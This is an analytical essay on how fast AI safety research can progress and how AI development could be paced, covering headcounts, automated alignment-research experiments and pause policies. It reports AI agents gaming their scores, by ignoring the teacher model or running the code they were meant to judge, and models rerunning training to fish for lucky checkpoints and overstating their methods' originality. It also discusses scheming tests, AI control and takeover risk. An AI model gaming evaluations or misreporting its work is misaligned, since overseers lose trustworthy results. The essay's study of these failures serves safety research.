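Adding researchers is the obvious way to speed up safety research, and it could also make progress steadier. Suppose a decisive insight can come from any of several independent research directions, each with a memoryless waiting time that averages 30 years. If researchers pursue one direction, the chance of getting the insight within ten years is 28%. If they pursue ten, it is 96%. The exact date still depends on luck, but that matters little to someone who needs the insight within ten years.

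More researchers can make progress steadier even if, as Soares expects of research leaders, they hardly make it faster. If each research direction needs ten years and then a random wait that averages 20, a single direction takes 30 years on average, give or take 20. With twenty independent directions pursued in parallel, the first success takes 11 years on average, give or take one. Adding another twenty would shorten that average by only six months, but a planner could predict the date of the first success to within about a year.

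Both calculations assume the directions are independent. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds when each has a 10% chance on its own. In the middle column, all the attempts rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, and if it is wrong, they all fail.

| Attempts | Independent | One shared assumption | Exact copies |
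|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 50 | over 99% | 50% | 10% |

When attempts share an assumption, increasing their number from ten to fifty adds only five percentage points. The benefit of a bigger field therefore depends on how differently its researchers think, which is harder to measure than their number.

### How many people work on safety

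McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, up from 300 in 2022, and that another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical questions. McAleese guessed the number at each organization after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Britain's AI Security Institute had the largest technical team on the list, with 50 people, followed by Anthropic with 40.

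The true number is probably higher. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, while the list has 30. Another noticed that McAleese's newer estimates for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and suggested that the current count might need to rise by 50–100%, to between 900 and 1,200. The field is still small, and the columnist Olson (2026) thought in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

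McAleese's fitted curve grows by 21% a year, which doubles the field in a little over three and a half years. Actual growth may be faster, because the curve is based on each organization's present staff, even for earlier years. For example, it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. A commenter estimated that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30–40% a year. If that rate is 35% and safety stays at 21%, the safety field will more than double in five years, but its size relative to capabilities will fall by about two fifths.

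Most of these people don't work on the kind of insight that Wentworth and Soares are waiting for. The closest category in McAleese's list is agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and pursue them. The organizations still active in it had eight people in total. Soares wanted a hundred fairly independent attempts on the central problem. A field of 600 people could make that many, but growth won't produce them if newcomers keep joining other kinds of work.

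### Whether large fields explore more

In *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment than it seems*, Woods and Ace (2022) called for tens of thousands of safety researchers working for several decades. Woods argued that more people would start more research agendas, which would raise the odds that one of them is right.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that a company with a hard technical problem assigns its best people to it, and hardly ever assigns 10,000. That many newcomers to alignment would pursue whatever they could measure, as psychologists had pursued statistical significance. The commenter added that large groups tend to conform. In the commenter's view, countries' policies varied much less during COVID-19 than in earlier pandemics, even though more countries and scientists were able to respond. The commenter saw the same conformity in alignment, where the number of research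 groups had grown rapidly but nearly all the agendas were at least five years old.

Woods replied that 10,000 people could spread out over hundreds of organizations rather than all work together, and that it would be strange if having more start-ups led to less innovation. The commenter answered that start-ups can at least tell from their profits whether they are succeeding, while alignment has no comparable measure. Woods agreed that the field couldn't yet make good use of so many people.

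Woods gave two other explanations for the lack of new agendas. The earliest alignment researchers had to invent their own, but later arrivals could join an existing one. The field also encouraged newcomers to be humble and find a mentor, so they deferred to their seniors. These explanations partly support the commenter's point, since people who join existing agendas add more work on the same ideas. Paying some newcomers specifically to start something different might help.

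At least one new direction, AI control, has appeared since. It took shape in 2023 and develops safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to get around them. The organizations that McAleese lists under AI control had about eleven people in 2025. One case can't settle the argument, but it shows that a new agenda can start with very few people.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

AI agents are much cheaper to add than people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a safety problem to work on.

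The problem was how a weak model can train a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A small model judged which of two chat answers was better, and a model about eight times its size had to learn from these often mistaken judgments. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap the larger model, or student, recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

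For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct training data, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, sharing findings and code. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. They recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, so the agents had about seven times as long. But the agents' time cost about $22 an hour, so it is easy to buy more.

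The agents' success only partly carried over to other tasks. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another worked in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) both describe the method that failed in production as the agents' most effective. But according to the technical account by Wen and colleagues, that method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, so the null result is weaker evidence against the 97% method than the two reports suggest. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did a poor job of drawing out the production model's own preferences,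 which the tested method relies on.

Without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had. Detailed instructions about how to work also reduced their progress. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for the agents' weaker sense of which ideas are promising.

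That depends on having a score the agents can't cheat. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had chosen this problem because it had a clear measure of success.

### Ten failures and many similar ideas

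In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score for how much of the gap to perfect behavior the method had closed. The agent repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

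On deception, one team of AI agents made more than 150 attempts, and its best method closed 82% of the gap. Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. This compares the best of many AI attempts with the average human proposal. The agents' best method scored only about a fifth higher than the best human proposal, and the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. The highest of 150 noisy scores will also include some luck.

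For all ten failures, the best score so far climbed steadily as attempts accumulated, though a best-so-far score can never fall. More attempts made progress on each failure smoother, but the final results were uneven, ranging from 26% of the gap closed for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

The researchers then tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%. This is encouraging for the prospect of each generation of AI helping to align the next. However, Sonnet 5 was trying directly to improve the score on an audit of these ten failures, while Anthropic's training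 has many other aims. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

The agents proposed very similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of them used one published technique, which trains a model on its own answers from cases where it didn't give in to the user. On power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, another standard method. Like the newcomers Woods described, the agents mostly joined an existing agenda.

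This didn't seem to hurt them. Teams that explored a wider range of ideas did no better, and 30 runs that began from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. In April, however, different starting directions had made a large difference. Perhaps the August problems already had published techniques that worked once someone refined them, whereas the best published method in April recovered less than a quarter of the gap. If so, variety matters most on problems where existing ideas work poorly, which are the ones a decisive insight would have to solve.

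Chen and colleagues also forced agents to be original by rejecting any method that an AI judge considered too familiar. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from about 40 to about 65, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the more original method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So agents can produce unusual ideas when required to, but two cases are too few to tell how often this improves results.

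### Refinements or new approaches

In Yin and Wang's terms, these agents mostly made refinements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether AI could come up with a new approach. Epoch AI asked models to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips, and no internet access, to find something comparable.

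Sol's method, which seems to combine existing ones, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. It would have achieved 35% if it hadn't also made training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also wrote up their methods as more original than they were.

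Newer models that already knew the technique still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial copy, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. So coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. The test also covers only one invention, which was chosen because it had worked. Most human teams given the same computing time might not have found one as good.

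Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. A companion post from AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), lists creativity and judgment among the things the agents lacked.

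It would be hard to say the same of AI in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July someone using Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, also appeared that month.

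The best test of adding many more researchers came in September 2026, when about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, published that month. They showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If all the agents worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. Soares thinks some alignment research needs 25 years however many people work on it, but at least one famous mathematics problem took far less time once the earlier groundwork was in place.

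However, the agents may not have come up with the approach. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out an existing approach. That is still impressive, but it is closer to what they do in safety research.

Differences between the models may explain part of the contrast with Epoch AI's test, since several of the mathematical results came from internal systems stronger than the commercially available ones. Mathematics also suits AI because a computer can check every step of a proof, so an agent can find out whether a lemma is correct before building on it. In Epoch AI's test, the agents had to learn from slow, noisy experiments and could easily mistake luck for progress.

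Much of the alignment problem hasn't yet been stated as a theorem to prove. If someone stated part of it that way, thousands of AI agents could start on a proof the same week, and a result that now looks decades away might take days. Until then, the slow step is stating the problem, which Wentworth suspected was the hard part.

### Limits to working in parallel

Most economic models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

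Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a second ingredient to the usual model. Besides researchers, a field needs "parallelization technology", the means to divide work up, coordinate it and put the results together. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer:

useful effort = the smaller of (research effort available, research effort the field can coordinate)

A laboratory that has 10,000 agents but can coordinate only 1,000 gains nothing by adding another 10,000. Better coordination tools could increase its useful effort tenfold. Shared forums, like those in Anthropic's experiments, are a simple tool of this kind. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 23% to 17%, although they tried this only once.

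What happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how fast the ability to coordinate improves.

| How fast coordination improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | It keeps accelerating, as in the usual models |
| Faster than technology as a whole, but slower than research effort | It still accelerates without limit, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

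Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Anthropic's setups would suit this test well, but the published experiments used small teams, so they don't show what happens with hundreds or thousands of agents.

Two of Trammell's limits matter especially for safety. The first is that copies of one model share the same biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI teams are much less varied than human ones, though developers might eventually train them to be more varied. The second is that some experiments have to run one after another. If a safety result takes six consecutive month-long rounds of testing, adding more agents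 won't produce it in under six months.

Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem. Five agents training models for half an hour each could run up to 480 experiments in 48 hours. If a failure appears only after a model has worked for two days, the same five agents could run only five experiments in that time. Progress on such failures would be slower and less steady, because it would depend on far fewer experiments.

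Better AI can shorten some of these steps as well as add to the number of researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people tried to make a training program run faster with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. That is a useful gain on a task with a clear measure of success, but a better model wouldn't shorten a test that has to run for a month.

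### When nobody can check the results

Adding AI researchers could also make safety research look steadier than it is. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues expected AI agents to produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, partly because reviewers may not recognize the agents' mistakes. For example, an agent might make a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make, such as naming a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

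The amount of research can also mislead people. Suppose someone thinks the next model is 50% likely to be scheming, and AI agents then produce ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe than if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken idea of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would lower the chance only to 33%. With each new paper, the field would seem to move steadily closer to certainty, even though researchers learned almost nothing after the first.

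Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse with AI because agents have the same training, write far more than people can read, and may eventually invent the measures by which others judge their work. A flaw in such a measure would affect everything agents later did to improve their scores on it.

The April and August studies mostly avoid this danger, because people chose the measures and could check the winning methods. Their success is good evidence that more agents can make work faster and steadier on failures that researchers already know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of alignment, where a larger workforce could steadily produce more mistakes along with its results.

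Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people have time to check. A separate agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research from those experiments alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would show how much of the research the experiments had captured. This would make the evidence easier to read and leave fewer hidden connections between papers. The method couldn't reveal an error that runs through all the original research, because a faithful summary would contain the error too.

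## Planning when safety and capabilities advance in different patterns

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew on a whiteboard when they expected advanced AI to arrive. They then tried to do the same for when researchers would solve alignment. Very few of them had ever estimated this, and their estimates were around 2037.

The organizers used this guess to estimate the probability that safety would come first. They modeled the date of a solution as a bell curve centered on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, which gives about a two-thirds chance of a solution between 2027 and 2047. For AI, they used the forecasting site Metaculus's predictions of when a weak form of artificial general intelligence would appear. They drew random pairs of dates, one from each distribution, and safety came first in 59% of the pairs. The bell curve extends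 into the past, so it gave about a 7% chance that someone had solved alignment before the group met. Leaving out those impossible dates lowers the result to about 56%.

A reader objected that drawing the two dates separately treats them as independent, though they almost certainly aren't. Better AI speeds up safety research, so if one date comes early, the other probably will too. If companies hold a model back until they can make it safe, a late safety solution also delays advanced AI. The organizers agreed and said they meant the calculation only as an illustration.

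The correlation between the dates when safety and advanced AI arrive can matter a lot. Suppose each date has a standard deviation of ten years and people expect safety 3.1 years before advanced AI. If the dates are independent, safety comes first 59% of the time. If their correlation is 0.9, they usually come early or late together, so the gap between them varies less and safety comes first 76% of the time. But if people expect safety 3.1 years after advanced AI, the same correlation lowers safety's chance of coming first from 41% to 24%.

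Even with a correct probability, a planner couldn't decide what to do without also knowing how much an extra year would improve the odds. That depends on whether safety advances in many steps or a few.

### What an extra year is worth

Imagine three fields in which making advanced AI safe takes five years on average. The first needs 25 equal steps in order, each with a memoryless wait averaging about ten weeks. The second needs four insights in order, with an average wait of 15 months for each. The third needs a single insight with a constant hazard rate, so its chance of success within t years is 1 − e^(−t/5). The table shows the chance that each field finishes in time.

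| Years available | 25 steps | Four insights | One insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 1% | 18% |
| 3 | 1% | 22% | 45% |
| 4 | 16% | 40% | 55% |
| 5 | 53% | 57% | 63% |
| 6 | 84% | 71% | 70% |
| 8 | over 99% | 88% | 80% |

A field that needs one insight is more likely to meet a short deadline than a field that needs 25 steps. The 25-step field has almost no chance of succeeding within three years, because it would need good luck on many steps, while the one-insight field needs it only once. Needing even four insights makes early success much less likely. The one-insight and 25-step fields are equally likely to have succeeded a little after year five. After that, the 25-step field does better because its good and bad luck average out, while the one-insight field still has a one-in-five chance of not having succeeded after eight years.

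A fifth year raises the chance of success by 37 percentage points in the 25-step field but by only 8 in the one-insight field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He would be right about a 25-step field with four years left, where two more years would raise the chance of success from 16% to 84%. In the one-insight field, they would raise it from 55% to 70%. With only one year left, two more years would hardly help the 25-step field but would raise the one-insight field's chance from 18% to 45%.

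A planner in the 25-step field can also estimate how much an extension would help. If researchers have taken 20 steps after four years, they have a 56% chance of finishing with one more year. If they have taken only 15, the chance is 3%, and the planner should ask for much more time or change the plan. In the one-insight field, the chance of finishing in the coming year is always 18%, so one more year is never clearly enough.

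These figures assume that the arrival date of advanced AI is known. Capabilities have mostly grown smoothly, which makes that date easier to forecast, but OpenAI's faster pretraining progress in 2026 showed that the trend can change within months. If advanced AI arrived without warning, after a memoryless wait that also averaged five years, safety would come first 38% of the time with 25 steps, 41% with four insights and 50% with one. An unpredictable deadline is worst for a field that advances in small steps, because such a field is unlikely to finish early if the deadline comes early.

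### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

A government that slows AI down would like to promise that the danger will never exceed some level and that the delay won't be long enough for a rival country to take the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when the government can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much protection a given amount of safety research provides (safety productivity), which nobody has measured.

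Most of the numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In its worked example, AI goes from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months. At full speed, the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75%. Careful regulation could cut that to about 40%, and the United States could delay for about a year before China caught up.

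Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that protects against every later model. If the stock amounts to K halvings, then

hazard = unprotected hazard × (1/2)^K

The unprotected hazard has one part that depends on how capable the current model is, and another that depends on how fast developers are moving to a stronger one. Gan then calculates the least time in which safety research could make the final model acceptable:

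1. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month. Without any safety knowledge, simply running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing a hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. At full speed, the developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety, and each month of this research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Spending all of its computing power on safety makes knowledge grow only about 2.7 times as fast, because returns diminish. One halving then takes 2.9 months.
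4. The 5.8 halvings therefore take at least 17.2 months of full-effort research.

Development can last 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. The halvings fit within that time if safety research is as productive as Gan assumed, because they then take 17.2 months. If it is less than 57% as productive, they take more than 30 months and the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy. The regulator therefore needs evidence that safety productivity is above some minimum, rather than an optimistic average.

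Even 57% leaves no time to develop the AI. Gan's solution is to spend a year only on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the same capability research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value, and at 69% the chance of catastrophe is 8%. However, customers get no service for 30 months. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the assumed value could choose a version with much less lost service, which starts with seven and a half months of pure safety research.

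The ceiling alone gives less protection than it seems to, since an industry that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have about a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plan does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

Gan presents these numbers as consequences of the AI Futures Project's guesses, and they depend heavily on early safety knowledge remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumed for the plan to work. Wentworth and Soares expect much more than half to become useless.

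### When the knowledge arrives in lumps

In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows a little every month. The promises become much harder to keep if that knowledge comes instead from a few discoveries at random times.

At the assumed productivity, 30 months of full-effort research yields about ten halvings, far more than the 5.8 needed. But the same average could come from discoveries worth 3.4 halvings each, arriving at random, with an average of three in that period. The regulator would then need at least two discoveries, and there is a 5% chance of none and a 15% chance of exactly one. The plan would therefore fail a fifth of the time, even though safety research is on average as productive as Gan assumed. With an average of thirty discoveries, each a tenth the size, it would fail less than 1% of the time.

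A fifth is an underestimate, because the discoveries also have to come before the dangerous models do. The year of pure safety research would produce no discoveries 30% of the time.

A minimum for average productivity therefore no longer guarantees anything. A regulator can still enforce the ceiling by holding development back until the second discovery, but then the delay has no upper limit. The wait for two discoveries averages 20 months, and one time in twenty it lasts more than 47 months. A regulator who keeps the deadline instead has to accept some chance of exceeding the ceiling.

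Progress that comes in rare jumps also makes the minimum harder to establish. Gan concludes that measuring how much safety research reduces the hazard would make the joint promise feasible. If knowledge builds up smoothly, a year of careful measurement might be enough. But if it depends on rare discoveries, seeing one in a year is weak evidence of how often they occur. By the usual 95% standard, it rules out only rates below about one every twenty years.

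### Dividing the effort

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a developer should take computing power for safety research from its customers or from its capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes everyone wait longer for better AI. In the main scenario, taking it from customers is cheaper and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

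That answer reverses if capability research uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing power, because cutting it then loses less time. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A company like that should reduce capability research's share of its computing power.

Gan also finds that most of the extra safety research should come early, because early knowledge protects against more of the later models. The random timing of discoveries is another reason to start early. If a discovery takes five years on average, funding added in the last six months is unlikely to produce it in time unless that funding greatly speeds up the work.

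The next decision is how to divide effort within safety research. A hypothetical planner thinks safety is equally likely to need the 25 steps or the one insight, and can fund work on refining current methods, the search for the insight, or both. Either kind of work takes five years on average if it gets all the effort, and ten if it gets half.

| Division of effort | Success within 6 years | Success within 12 years |
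|---|---|---|
| All on refinement | 42% | 50% |
| All on the insight | 35% | 45% |
| Half on each | 23% | 77% |

Splitting the effort is clearly the best of the three choices with twelve years but the worst with six, because in six years half the effort gets the refiners only about halfway, and unfinished steps protect nobody in this example. A mixed portfolio works only if each part is large enough to finish, though people often recommend one whenever they are unsure.

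Diminishing returns weaken this result. If halving the effort slows the work by only 29%, as in Gan's formula for capability research, an even split succeeds 40% of the time within six years, about as often as refinement alone. A team searching for an insight may also need only a few people. Someone who holds the decisive-insight view should therefore pay for many small, independent searches, while someone who holds the steady view should put most of the money into methods that are already improving and spread the rest among ways of testing them.

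How patient funders should be also depends on which view is right. If a project needs one insight that takes five years on average, a funder who cancels after two years without a result will close two thirds of such projects, all of which would have succeeded eventually. Some projects are hopeless, but if half are, two years without a result lower the chance that a particular project is sound only from 50% to 40%, which is a poor reason to stop. In the 25-step field, by contrast, a team that has completed no steps in two years is almost certainly stuck.

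Pressure to show results soon is growing. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted towards quicker results, which makes sense if safety research advances steadily or if advanced AI is very close. The AI Futures Project warns that its own preferred regulation, a cap on each company's current risk, may not give companies enough reason to do long-run alignment research. Better monitoring can help a company meet the cap this month, while a theory that might be ready in eight years can't. Long projects would need separate funding that doesn't depend on the company's current risk score.

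### When to pause

In Gan's models, it is better to pause early. In the main scenario, the developer stops capability research for a year at the start of the 18 months and gives the freed computing power to safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later starting date does better. Pausing in the last month or two increases the risk, because the model in use is already very dangerous and there is little development left for new safety knowledge to make safer.

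The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risk is highest and smarter AI can do more of the safety research. Amodei similarly argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment on the models of that time was like learning human psychology from bacteria.

Gan tested how strongly such arguments favor delaying a pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive as capability rises, pausing immediately is still best. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, the best time to start the pause is a little after month nine. Even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. A late pause also can't undo months when the danger has already exceeded the ceiling.

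The disagreement depends mostly on how long safety knowledge stays useful. On the steady view, each generation of methods builds on the one before, so the knowledge lasts and an early pause is the better choice. On the decisive-insight view, work tied to current models may be obsolete before the dangerous ones arrive. That is a reason to pause later, but not to delay the search for the insight, which can go on at any time and needs as many years as possible.

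Gan also considers the case in which safety research produces no protection. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the developer moves faster afterwards and spends less time at each dangerous level. A one-year pause at the start therefore still lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, but one that starts after about month 13 raises it. The small benefit of an early pause assumes that moving faster between models adds no danger of its own. If haste causes mistakes, a pause without safety progress could easily do harm.

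If progress is unpredictable, the best plan is to be able to pause at short notice. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out moderate limits now, partly so that governments and auditors know how to run stricter ones. That preparation is useful whenever a pause is needed.

### Releasing models by date or by evidence

A rule can set when companies may go ahead or what they must show first. Gan points out that setting the time makes the delay predictable, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Requiring companies to show something first limits the risk but makes the length of the delay uncertain. In Gan's scenario, a risk ceiling delays companies by a year if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

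The AI Futures Project's four options include both kinds:

- Companies stop improving their best models for a while and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- They spend at least 70% of it on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for capability research.
- They use only models at least nine months old to do AI research.
- Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it at, for example, 1% a month.

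The group considers the last option the best if a government can run it well. It rewards a company for using a safer but slower design or for withdrawing a model that misbehaves, whereas a fixed share of computing power treats careful and careless companies alike. But assessors would have to estimate something nobody has measured, while companies pressed them for a low figure. The group also notes that 1% is lenient compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

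Anthropic has begun to slow down voluntarily, using rules of both kinds. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait could grow. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) adds that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

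Fourteen days is long enough to test a model, and much longer than the 24-hour review that missed the worst behavior of Mythos Preview, but it is far too short for new research. In the one-insight field, the chance that the insight arrives is under 1% in any given 14 days, about 2% in six weeks and about 5% in 90 days. In the 25-step field, 14 days is enough for about a fifth of one step. Even so, 14-day waits can add up to twelve weeks a year for a company that brings a new model into its research every two months.

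Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development altogether and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as a belief in "operational excellence" and moderate caution, and considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. They disagree largely about the pattern of progress. Modest delays give engineers time to finish if good engineering steadily makes AI safer. But a well-run company can carry out every planned check and still lack what it needs if safety depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

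If safety research advances steadily, setting a release date can work reasonably well if planners leave a margin. In the 25-step field, a release date eight years away is safe more than 99% of the time. If progress depends on a decisive insight, no date is safe, so release has to depend on evidence of safety. Release also has to depend on evidence when planners don't know which view is right, because this allows release soon after a lucky discovery and delays it if research keeps failing. This approach only works if the evidence is good, and current safety scores can improve without the danger falling.

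In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that can learn about a technology's dangers by using it more widely or by waiting. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the firm can scale up in a given time, gives the best worst-case guarantee however the firm learns. A regulator also has no reason to abandon the limit later, which isn't true of other rules with the same guarantee. This is a good argument for a speed limit when nobody can predict what the next model will reveal. But learning that a technology is dangerous is different from learning how to make it safe, and a speed limit doesn't ensure that anyone will learn how to make it safe.

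Any rule based on evidence also needs a plan in case the evidence doesn't come. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. In that case, the hold would last about a year at most, whatever the safety research had found. A year would give the one-insight field an 18% chance of success. The group thinks an international agreement could allow years or even decades, and ten years would give the same field an 86% chance. People who expect safety to depend on a rare insight therefore have more reason to want such an agreement than people who think the work is nearly finished. They also have more to fear from its collapse, because computing power left unused during a long agreement could then make AI advance very fast.

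## Signs that could announce progress in safety

A warning that a decisive advance is near would be useful even to people who can't predict when it will come. With two years' notice, a government could extend a pause on AI development instead of abandoning it, and a funder could keep paying a team it was about to drop. Studies of science can help, but most forecast what kind of work tends to matter or which published papers will matter. Few forecast when a field will advance, and the evidence for those forecasts is the weakest.

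### What kind of work tends to matter

Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, studied nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. They treated each paper as a combination of the keywords that describe its subject and the journals it cites. Their model learned which of these had appeared together in earlier years and estimated how likely each new combination was.

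The model gives every keyword a number for each of many hidden themes, showing how strongly the keyword belongs to that theme. To score a combination, it multiplies the keywords' numbers within each theme and adds up the products. Then

novelty = −log(sum of the products)

Suppose there are only two themes, medicine and computing. "Insulin" scores 0.9 and 0.1 on them, and "diabetes" scores 0.8 and 0.2. The sum for this pair is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which gives a novelty of 0.30. If "compiler" scores 0.1 and 0.9, combining it with "insulin" gives a sum of 0.18 and a novelty of 1.71.

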